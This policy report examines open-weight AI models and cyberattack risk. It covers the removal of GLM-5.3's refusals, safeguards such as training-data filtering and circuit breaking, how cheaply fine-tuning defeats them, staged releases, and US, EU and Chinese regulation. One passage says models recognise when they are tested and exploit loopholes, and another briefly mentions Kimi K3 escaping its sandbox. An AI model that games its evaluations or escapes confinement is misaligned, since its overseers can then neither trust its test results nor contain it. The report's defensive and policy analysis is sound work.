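The researchers didn't need an unrestricted or private copy of GLM-5.3. They used it through hosting companies, including Z.ai, and described the task as a security exercise. No host blocked them, and the model never refused. Hosts with stricter monitoring might have stopped the work, pushing an attacker towards running the model privately at greater expense. Ament and colleagues did not try the same attack through a closed model with its safeguards on, so they did not measure how much difference those safeguards would have made. They make no claim about whether open-weight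 models will help attackers or defenders more overall.

### What November and December added

Since October, there has been more news about what open-weight models can do than about harm traced to them. Kimi K3.1 Pro did well in AISI's December tests, but no public report appears to trace an attack to it. The FBI's November warning about ARTEX concerned a harness, not a particular model.

A month without reports of harm is weak evidence, for the same reason it was in early October. The autumn rise in CrowdStrike's count of attacks using agents is also weak evidence, because the count doesn't distinguish open-weight models from closed ones.

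The case that missing safeguards matter would be much stronger if investigators began finding private or unrestricted copies of models on attackers' seized servers, or messages in which attackers said they had switched after losing accounts with closed models. It would be weaker if attackers kept using hosted services and cover stories even when unrestricted copies were easy to get.

### When refusals stop defenders

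The benefits of a release need the same test as its harms. Defenders' best example of a benefit comes from the July attack on Hugging Face, when the company's security team turned to GLM-5.2 after hosted closed models refused to analyse the attack data.

Supporters of open models took this as proof that openness makes people safer. *When guardrails go wrong*, a letter published by the online education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the incident a clear example of how open models make cyber defence easier. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reports that Papadatos, of the risk group SaferAI, considers this overstated.

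The incident shows that an open-weight model was useful when others were unavailable, but not that defenders need models that never refuse. GLM-5.2 usually refuses people who state a malicious purpose, and Hugging Face had no such purpose. A closed model could have done the same job if its developer had approved the company in advance. But one of Anthropic's safeguards interrupted an approved researcher who was testing phone apps, so approval isn't always enough. Running a model on the defenders' own machines avoids that risk during an emergency.

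Saxe argues that if attackers can already run GLM-5.2 in private, withholding the best closed models mainly hurts defenders. Saxe would give security teams and their suppliers much wider access, even if some attackers got it too. Uren similarly reads a June warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as an admission that nobody can keep powerful hacking abilities from adversaries.

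Anthropic agrees with Saxe that capable open-weight models are dangerous but reached the opposite conclusion about access. It limited Mythos Preview to selected defenders so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. The defenders found more than 10,000 flaws. Their head start lasted from April until late August, when Z.ai published GLM-5.3. Whether it justified keeping the model from everyone else depends on how many fixes reached users in time.

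Saxe argued in June that defenders were fixing newly discovered flaws much faster than attackers were exploiting them. The PHP leak shows how easily defenders can lose that advantage. Even a published fix doesn't protect a system until someone installs it properly. Alpine Linux had upgraded GitLab, but the upgrade didn't patch the underlying flaw in Ruby, the programming language GitLab runs on.

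## What developers can do before releasing weights

Until it publishes a model's weights, a developer controls what the model learns, how its safeguards work and whether anyone outside gets a copy.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Removing a model's refusals gives access to whatever dangerous knowledge its weights contain. Developers can try to keep the model from learning that knowledge by filtering it out of the training data. Anyone who wanted it later would then have to teach it to the model, which takes more work than removing refusals.

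In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering on biology that could be relevant to weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. A simple program first searched every document for blocklisted words such as "pathogen". More than 90% of the documents contained few or none of these words and went straight into the training data. A small language model could then check whether the rest really concerned the dangerous subject. This check used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this check and removed everything the blocklist had caught, about 8% to 9% of the documents.

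They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to biological weapons. Always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their general knowledge did not noticeably decline.

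O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The models were still substantially resistant after 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as earlier safeguards had withstood.

This is the best published result for a safeguard that has to survive changes to the weights, but the attempt to defeat it took only about 17 hours on two GPUs, or roughly $70 at the $2 per GPU-hour that Anthropic paid when it altered GLM-5.3. The added text was only about 0.06% as long as the original training data. The experiment doesn't show how long the filter would hold up against a state, which could use far more compute and text.

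Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing facts. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered well when given the abstract. An agent that can search the web could therefore get around some of the filtering. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the text can also read it without the model's help. But a model might still help a beginner combine many difficult papers. These questions didn't test that, because the researchers designed them to be trivial for non-experts who had the abstract.

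Training the filtered models on invented documents that taught false biology did not strengthen the defence. It often raised the models' scores, perhaps because they became familiar enough with the vocabulary to guess better.

It is hard to tell how well filtering works on larger models. By August 2025, several leading developers had said that they filter their training data, but none had explained precisely what they removed or how they checked the results. The other open experiments that O'Brien and colleagues cite used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

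### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Dangerous biology is a fairly narrow subject with its own vocabulary, and most users never need it. Hacking overlaps much more with ordinary work. Programmers and attackers both need to know how software uses memory, how a server checks passwords and why a program crashes. Filtering training data with a blocklist of security terms would remove manuals, bug reports and university courses, which would probably make the model worse at programming and at fixing flaws.

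O'Brien and colleagues think their method could work in other fields, but they tested only biology. The development of GLM-5.3 suggests another obstacle. According to Z.ai's page for the model on Hugging Face, GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training, the further training that follows the initial reading of text. The company's own tests show how much its hacking skills improved:

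| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (exploiting flaws in V8) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym, six-hour limit | 39 of 869 tasks | 130 of 869 tasks |

Models learn to write exploits partly through trial and error, which filtering the original training data would not prevent. A developer could leave hacking exercises out of post-training, which would probably slow the growth of these skills but might not stop it. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, published by DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai deliberately rewarded the model for finding flaws but did not intend to make it so much better at exploiting them. Z.ai wrote that the skill "developed faster than we expected".

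A model whose training data contained no exploits can still use facts supplied to it later, and this weakness also matters more for hacking. An agent attacking a network constantly reads new material, such as configuration files, error messages and source code, and can work out part of what it needs from them.

### Safeguards that resist modification

A developer can also let the model learn the material and then try to make its safeguards harder to undo. Ordinary refusal training is a weak basis for this because fine-tuning tends to add a thin "wrapper" around a model's abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves, according to 2023 research quoted by O'Brien and colleagues.

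Circuit breaking tries to change a model's internal processing as well as its outward behaviour. The developer collects harmful and harmless texts, then adjusts the model so that the harmful ones no longer produce the internal activity it needs to make sense of them. Its handling of the harmless texts should stay the same. A related method, latent adversarial training, disturbs the model's internal activity to provoke bad behaviour and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance.

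In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues wrote that people could consistently undo the existing methods within several hundred steps of further training, and sometimes much sooner. They compared circuit breaking, which had done best in an earlier benchmark, with their own filtering:

| Defence | Further training on the dangerous subject | Facts supplied with the question | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
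| Filtering | Resisted for 10,000 steps | Failed | Failed |
| Circuit breaking | Failed much sooner | Resisted | Failed |
| Filtering and circuit breaking | About as good as filtering alone | Resisted | Failed |

The two defences cover each other's weaknesses, so using both makes sense. But attackers can also combine methods, and all of the defences failed against combined attacks.

Circuit breaking also wore off quickly when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. A company that trained such a model on its own documents could therefore remove the safeguard by accident. The filtered models did not regain the dangerous knowledge from this training, because the Wikipedia text was on other subjects and didn't contain it.

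Claims that a safeguard is resistant depend on how hard the testers tried to defeat it. O'Brien and colleagues trained for more steps and on more examples than any earlier study they compared. A method that survives a short test may still fail a longer one, and a method that survives their 10,000 steps may fail with more training.

For hacking, circuit breaking has much the same problem as filtering. The developer needs one set of texts that represents the skills to remove and another that represents the skills to keep, but exploit code and ordinary code are hard to separate. A strong version could therefore damage the model's ability to program, while a weak one could leave most of its hacking skills intact.

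The best open-weight models of 2026 show little sign of a solution. Anthropic removed GLM-5.3's refusals for only a few thousand dollars. Z.ai hasn't said that it trained the model to resist such changes, so this didn't directly test such training. In July 2026, AISI wrote that no current approach guarantees safety, but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

### Testing the most dangerous version

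A developer that expects people to remove a model's safeguards can measure how dangerous the model would be without them. Standard safety tests don't measure this, because a model that refuses to write an exploit scores well whether or not it could write one.

Before publishing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI trained private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The biology copy practised tasks related to creating threats and could browse the web, while the hacking copy worked as an agent on capture-the-flag puzzles. Both did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below "High", a danger threshold in its safety framework.

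OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked whether attackers could raise the larger model to High capability through further training, and whether its release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that attackers could not reach High capability, even with the company's own training technology. On the second question, another open-weight model already scored about as well on most of the tests. Wallace and colleagues report that these results contributed to the decision to publish.

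Comparing a model with a fixed threshold is more useful than comparing it with existing open models. A developer that only checks whether its model goes far beyond existing open models could approve every small advance, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If each new model scored 10% higher than the last on some test, ten releases would multiply the score by about 2.6.

Even a fixed threshold relies on the testers finding the most capable version of the model. OpenAI had more skill and computing power than most attackers, so its failure to get the model to the threshold was good evidence at the time. But people can keep a downloaded model for years and connect it to better tools as they appear. The set-up alone can make a big difference, as it did in the Japanese tests of GLM-5.3.

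Models can also undermine the tests. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. As a result, dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Training a copy of the model to perform harmful tasks as well as it can may reduce this problem, but testers still need tasks hard enough to reveal what it can do.

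The gpt-oss result applies only to gpt-oss. Open-weight models have since become far better at hacking, so the same test on a recent one could well lead to the opposite decision. Z.ai's page for GLM-5.3 lists detailed benchmark scores but no results for a version altered to be more dangerous. Anthropic studied such a version and published its findings on 29 September 2026, a month after the weights came out. That was too late to affect the release, though the findings could still serve as a warning to defenders.

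### The staged release of GLM-5.3

When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it wrote that the model's abilities could help defenders but "also create clear dual-use risks" (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here*, 2026). The company therefore planned to have selected security partners test the model in controlled settings first, and to release the weights in about two weeks.

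Baptista and Chen, writing for Reuters that day, quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, who knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of weights before. He saw the delay as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open models.

The delay applied mainly to the weights. On the day of the announcement, Lambert noted that subscribers to Z.ai's coding plan could already use the model. Z.ai planned to reserve the model's most sensitive hacking functions for verified users through a "trusted access" programme. It could enforce this on its own service, where it also screened requests and monitored the model's work. These protections were meant to block attacks while still letting people fix bugs, teach security and run authorised tests.

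Engineers at the web hosting company Vercel used their early access to try GLM-5.3 as a tool for finding bugs in websites, according to the company's head, Guillermo Rauch. He expected the model's low price to make it "a boon for defensive security work". Z.ai launched a scanning service based on the model and a programme to audit selected open-source projects. It argued that small security teams and volunteer developers should have such tools too, instead of depending on a few companies with closed models.

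Z.ai was still holding back the full model's weights when DeepLearning.AI reported that it had already published those of a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash. Flash has 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for the full model, and is available under the permissive MIT licence.

The full weights appeared on 28 August. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that the licence requires a security review only for organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service. This condition could affect a handful of very large cloud companies, but not small hosts with weak checks. Z.ai's page on Hugging Face later showed 410,074 downloads in a month. The number of users is unknown because one person can download a model many times, but there were clearly too many copies to recall.

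Critics had already told Reuters that the safeguards would be harder to enforce once people could download and alter the model. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would be unable to control how people changed or used the published weights. The trusted access programme could still restrict customers of Z.ai's own service, but anyone else could get the same functions from a downloaded copy. Fasano and colleagues later got past the downloaded model's remaining safeguards in most of their attempts.

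OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict who can use their models' strongest hacking skills. DeepLearning.AI contrasts their approach, which requires organisations to register to use those skills for as long as the restrictions last, with Z.ai's vetting of partners, which protected the full model for two weeks.

### What a short delay buys

The two weeks gave Z.ai's partners time to search their own software for flaws before attackers had the weights. This helps somewhat, particularly with a website that its owner can repair the same day, but much less with software that customers have to update themselves. By Z.ai's count, its models had found over 1,000 high-risk or critical flaws, and maintainers would struggle to fix that many in two weeks.

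Defenders could also use stronger closed models to prepare. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, because companies with access to the best closed models can look for weaknesses before similar skills become available without safeguards. With a gap of four to seven months, two more weeks would add roughly a tenth to that time.

A delay is most valuable if the developer might decide not to release the weights. Z.ai announced an approximate release date before testing was complete and did not say which findings would change its plans. It may have had private criteria, but the public date would have made a reversal embarrassing and expensive.

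Two weeks also left little time for outsiders to test the model. CAISI published its assessment 20 days after the weights came out, and Anthropic published its own after 32 days. If both had started on 14 August and taken as long, neither would have finished before the release. A developer could give independent testers early access and wait for their results before choosing a release date.

Withholding the weights permanently would give more protection against misuse, as long as nobody stole them. Z.ai could still have sold access to GLM-5.3, with monitoring and account bans, and let security companies use more of its abilities. Users would have lost the privacy and independence of running the model themselves, which had helped Hugging Face in July.

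But withholding a model helps defenders only until another company releases a similar one. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, about ten weeks after those of GLM-5.3. AISI's tests of attacks on networks don't establish whether K3.1 Pro writes exploits as well as GLM-5.3. If it does, withholding GLM-5.3 would have given defenders those ten weeks, five times as long as Z.ai's delay. The gain could be much larger if several developers held back, though each would have a commercial reason to publish first.

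A developer can also publish a weaker model. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro, which could still sometimes get through a network with basic defences. Someone could also train the weakened skill back in. Without changing the base model, Z.ai more than tripled the number of ExploitGym tasks its model could solve. Few criminal groups could match Z.ai's resources, but a state might. A developer could estimate this risk by trying to restore the skill in a private copy, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and measuring how much computing power it takes.

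## Laws and government measures

Z.ai voluntarily delayed GLM-5.3 and Moonshot voluntarily weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro, but their competitors don't have to do the same. A law can bind every company it covers. Its usefulness against the misuse of open weights depends on who it requires to act, whether it applies to developers abroad, whether it still works once people have copies of the weights, and how much it burdens lawful users.

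Ordinary criminal law does well on most of these criteria. A ban on breaking into computers applies whichever model an attacker used and however many copies of it exist, and it does not restrict lawful users. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which people use AI to break into computers. But prosecutors have to identify the attackers and get them into court. Many of the suspects in the documented campaigns speak Chinese or Russian, and some may work for a state that would never hand them over. Governments have therefore also looked at developers, hosting companies and the supply of chips.

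### What current law requires

Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 53 exempts the developer of an open-source model from writing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, if the weights are public and the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

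The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10^25 calculations, and the European Commission can designate other models. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, even if the weights are public. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model, which would work for a hosted model but would not retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

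The EU's AI Act hardly affects people who remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the change uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Anthropic used far less than that to remove GLM-5.3's refusals.

California, New York and Illinois have laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models. These laws mainly require companies to publish their safety plans and report incidents. They don't stop anyone from publishing weights. They also apply mostly to companies with high revenue, which a company that gives its models away may not have.

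China's rules could matter most for the best open-weight models because they directly bind the developers Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The main rules, the Interim Measures for generative AI services, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Their first content rule requires output to uphold "core socialist values". They do not require a model to pass a test of hacking ability before its developer publishes the weights worldwide.

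| Law | Status in December 2026 | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | In force since August 2025 | Companies placing models on the EU market | Documentation, plus testing and risk reduction for models with systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with most duties starting at $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
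| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| China's Interim Measures | In force since August 2023 | Companies serving the public in mainland China | Content rules, plus security assessments for services that could influence public opinion |

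The EU has postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those rules cover uses such as education and the courts, so the delay makes little difference to the misuse of open-weight models.

### Why training compute is a poor threshold

Several of these laws apply only to models trained with more than a set number of calculations. A developer can work out this number without running any tests, and it used to be a fair guide to a model's ability. California's threshold is 10^26, ten times the EU's.

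Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. A rule that covers only models trained with 10^26 operations or more can therefore miss some of the most capable models in the world. Kaplan added that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high.

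Open-weight models can fall well below the training-compute thresholds in EU and California law. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters the model uses for each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. According to Moonshot's 2025 technical report, Kimi K2 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That gives about 3 × 10^24 operations, less than a third of the EU's threshold and about 3% of California's. Kimi K3 is much larger and probably took more compute to train.

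Better training methods worsen the problem over time. Suppose the computing needed to reach a given level of ability fell by two-thirds every year. Matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would then take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, which is below both thresholds.

A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold, but the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill its sponsors have since revised, allows only increases. That text also requires the regulator to set the threshold so that it captures the models that present catastrophic risk, which might mean lowering it as efficiency improves.

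Training compute is also a poor guide to a model's particular skills. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 without training a new base model. The July text counts the compute used for later training, but that may add little to the total.

A threshold based on tested abilities avoids these problems. Anyone with the hardware can test a published model, even if its developer won't cooperate. But the result depends on the test set-up, as the Japanese tests of GLM-5.3 showed, so a regulator that stopped testing after a low first score could badly underestimate a model's abilities.

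### The June 2026 sequence

Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. A developer could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to be covered, based on a classified test of their hacking skills. The order rules out compulsory licensing, and its text does not exclude open-weight models.

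On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Access returned on 1 July.

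Days after the shutdown, Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone could download without a licence. According to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to government-vetted organisations.

Critics saw the framework as licensing in practice. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same view in June. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, described the process as "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that a compulsory permit system would need a basis in an existing statute or a new law from Congress.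 The administration already had export control powers that it could use at once.

### Why the framework leaves out open weights

The order left the details to the agencies, which excluded open models. In August, Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the unpublished framework covers only closed models with leading capabilities and national security risks. The framework explicitly does not restrict open models after release. During a review, companies have to limit their employees' access, store the model securely and keep detailed logs.

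These precautions could work before a company publishes a model's weights, but they would be pointless once anyone can download them. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that even companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were considering extending the framework to open models.

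Extending Trump's AI framework to open-weight models would do little about the strongest ones while Chinese companies make them. Companies submit models partly to stay on good terms with the government, and a source told Axios that "China doesn't care about that". Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Including open-weight models would matter more if American companies such as Reflection caught up.

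### What restricting closed models achieves

GLM-5.2 was far behind even the older Mythos Preview at building exploits, so it did not replace the models that Anthropic switched off. But by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in the British tests of attacks on whole networks. A restriction on Mythos 5 could therefore have kept that skill from most attackers for about five months.

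Those months help only if defenders can use the model in the meantime, as selected organisations could with Mythos Preview. The June directive was much less useful, because it led to a shutdown that cut off both defenders and attackers for 19 days.

Restricting access to closed models could also slow the progress of open-weight ones. Developers can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation, and American officials accuse Chinese companies of doing this with American models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in October it had faced industrial-scale distillation attempts and had introduced new safeguards against them. If distillation explains much of the recent progress of open-weight models, tighter access to closed models would widen the capability gap between the two, but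 nobody has shown publicly how much it explains.

RANE, a risk analysis company, warns that restrictions could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals win customers abroad. Lawfare, a national security law publication, carried a similar argument that denying rivals access to American models does not keep the United States ahead. A short, selective restriction does less harm than a general one, but even the June shutdown gave foreign customers a reason to prefer a model that nobody can switch off.

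### Measures aimed at Chinese developers

The US government can't order Moonshot to withhold its weights, but it can regulate American companies that host Chinese models or supply their developers. Axios reports that in 2025 the administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials also considered an advisory discouraging use of the models. More recently, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", according to Lawfare.

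The Commerce Department also weighed putting developers on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies can supply to a foreign organisation. Axios says a listing would effectively cut off American access without a licence. But the department had already listed Z.ai in January 2025, and the American host Together AI still offered Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in 2026. Zhou reports that, as of mid-October, the government had not used the list in response to the accusations of distillation.

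Many of these measures protect American users from Chinese models, but not from attackers who use those models. A rule that stops a bank from running Kimi K3.1 Pro may reduce the risk of hidden flaws or leaked data, but it doesn't stop a criminal in another country from using the same model to attack the bank.

Controls on chips apply before a model exists, so they can affect a foreign developer that ignores American law. Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, describes a Commerce Department rule issued on 16 November with immediate effect. Data centres abroad that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran, Cuba and some other countries must identify their end users. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now face extra licensing requirements. The department wants to stop Chinese companies from training models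 on American chips rented in third countries.

This could delay future models, but it does nothing about those already published. It could also encourage open releases, because a developer short of chips, as Moonshot was with Kimi K3, can publish the weights and let other companies run the model.

A January 2025 American export rule covered the weights of certain closed models but excluded published weights, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox*. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. American export rules also exclude most technology that is already public. Extending them to open models would require developers to check every customer, which an article in Just Security says would destroy "the core of open access" while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

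### Three bills before Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals for frontier AI that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, unlike the Senate draft described in September in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of the three has passed, and if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

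The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, including internal use. American developers would have to meet government safety standards before publishing weights, while they can still change or withhold the model. The United States can't place evaluators in Moonshot's offices in Beijing. It could test a Chinese model after publication, but people would already have copies.

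The draft would also hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This provision fits a case such as Kimi K3's escape from its sandbox better than a burglary that a criminal ordered, because the criminal intended the result. Damages would be hard to collect from a foreign company with no property in the United States.

The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". An emergency order could end all access to a hosted model within hours. It might also stop American companies from hosting an open-weight model, but private copies would keep running. Hashim and colleagues note that the emergency power would start almost immediately, while most of the other measures would take 18 months. With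 a capability gap of four to seven months, open-weight models would probably be well past today's best closed models by then.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. An earlier bill, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2025, would have required government testing of models above a compute threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Requiring approval before release suits open weights in one respect, because regulators cannot prevent copies from spreading afterward. But an American company might have to wait while a foreign competitor publishes a similar model. A refusal could also lead to a lawsuit, because American courts have treated some computer code as protected speech and have not settled whether this protection extends to weights.

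The FRONTIER Act, now led by Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards. The July text deals with open weights most directly. It lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a "substantial modification", if the change makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. For a release like that of GLM-5.3, whose weights came out two weeks after it became available as a service, the developer couldn't simply rely on an assessment of the hosted version, which has system-level safeguards.

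The same text defines catastrophic risk narrowly, requiring a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The losses in all AI-related complaints that the FBI received in 2025 add up to less than that amount. A model could therefore help with many frauds and small break-ins without meeting the definition.

### Proposals beyond the bills

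The main proposals affect different people, and most do nothing about existing copies:

| Proposal | Who must act | Developer abroad | Existing copies | Cost to lawful users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Developers | Can block local distribution only | No effect | Delays and fewer open models |
| Developer liability | Developers | Works if the company has local business or property | No effect | Developers may stop publishing weights |
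| Ban above a capability level | Developers | No effect without foreign cooperation | No effect | No private use of the strongest models |
| Limits on hosting unrestricted copies | Sharing sites and model hosts | Applies whoever made the model | Makes copies harder to find | Less access for researchers and writers |
| US–China agreement | Both governments and their developers | Covers developers in both countries | No effect | Depends on the agreed limits |

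A ban above a capability level would let companies publish weaker models and keep stronger ones behind an interface. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has taken a similar position. NTIA's 2024 report found too little evidence to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. It also recommended that the government monitor models for dangerous abilities, using "thresholds of concern". NTIA's *Policy Approaches* gives arguments for acting on evidence of such abilities, including that restricting the most advanced weights could make it harder for hostile countries to build on them.

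The hardest part of a national ban on publishing powerful open-weight models is choosing the level of ability at which it applies. A country that set the level at GLM-5.3's ability would forbid its own companies to publish something that everyone can already download from China. If it raised the level after every stronger foreign release, the ban would never stop a new ability from spreading, because foreign developers would always have released it first. A ban would work best in a country whose developers lead all others in open models.

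Limits on hosting unrestricted copies raise fewer cross-border problems. Hugging Face is an American company, so the United States could require it to remove modified versions of Chinese models as well as American ones. The platform now relies mainly on its own content policy. A law would still have to define an unrestricted copy without covering every model that answers awkward questions. Hosting limits would mostly affect people who can't alter a model themselves. Limits on paid access might do more, since they would also affect people who rent time on a large unrestricted model.

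Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, argues that policymakers should pay more attention to the firms that provide access to models. This approach would preserve open releases and place responsibility on companies that can see what their customers do, but it would not cover copies that people run privately.

### An agreement between the United States and China

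A joint limit by the US and China would answer the complaint that restrictions only help the other country's companies. In September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, and Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". Neither statement commits anyone to test or withhold open weights.

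China and the United States would both gain something from such a commitment. Criminals can use DeepSeek against Chinese hospitals as easily as against American ones, and neither government wants to be the only one restricting its companies. China also has direct authority over the developers that American law doesn't cover.

An agreement to limit the hacking ability of open-weight models would be easier to check than one covering secret models. Anybody could download and test the published weights, so a company would find it hard to hide a violation. But discovery would come too late to recall the model, so an effective agreement would need tests before release. The governments would also have to share enough about their hacking tests to agree on a limit, and the American test is classified. Developers in other countries could still publish models above the limit, though few of them currently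 compete with the best Chinese models.

### The case against restrictions

Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a concentration of power, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). If only a few companies or governments could run the strongest AI, they would decide who may use it and for what. In the June shutdown, for example, one letter to one company cut off users all over the world. This argument is stronger against permanent bans than against a test that a model can pass before release.

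Industry groups mostly cite competition. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing broad restrictions on open models. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, wanted the United States to develop more of them. Nvidia would benefit because it sells chips, which people need to run their own models.

Restrictions on American open models could also lead users to Chinese ones. A third article in Just Security argues that universities, start-ups and most governments can't afford to train frontier models and will build on whatever is open. If American companies stop releasing open models, research and public services around the world would come to depend on Chinese ones, while Chinese progress might not slow. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, warns that reviewing closed American models while exempting open ones could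 also help Chinese companies, because they make most of the best open models.

Few of these objections rule out all regulation. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban "a terrible idea" but argues that open models pose foreseeable risks in ordinary use and that their developers should have to reduce them like anyone else. This would burden users much less than a ban. For hacking, though, the proposal leaves open how developers could reduce the risk, since no known safeguard reliably survives changes to the weights.

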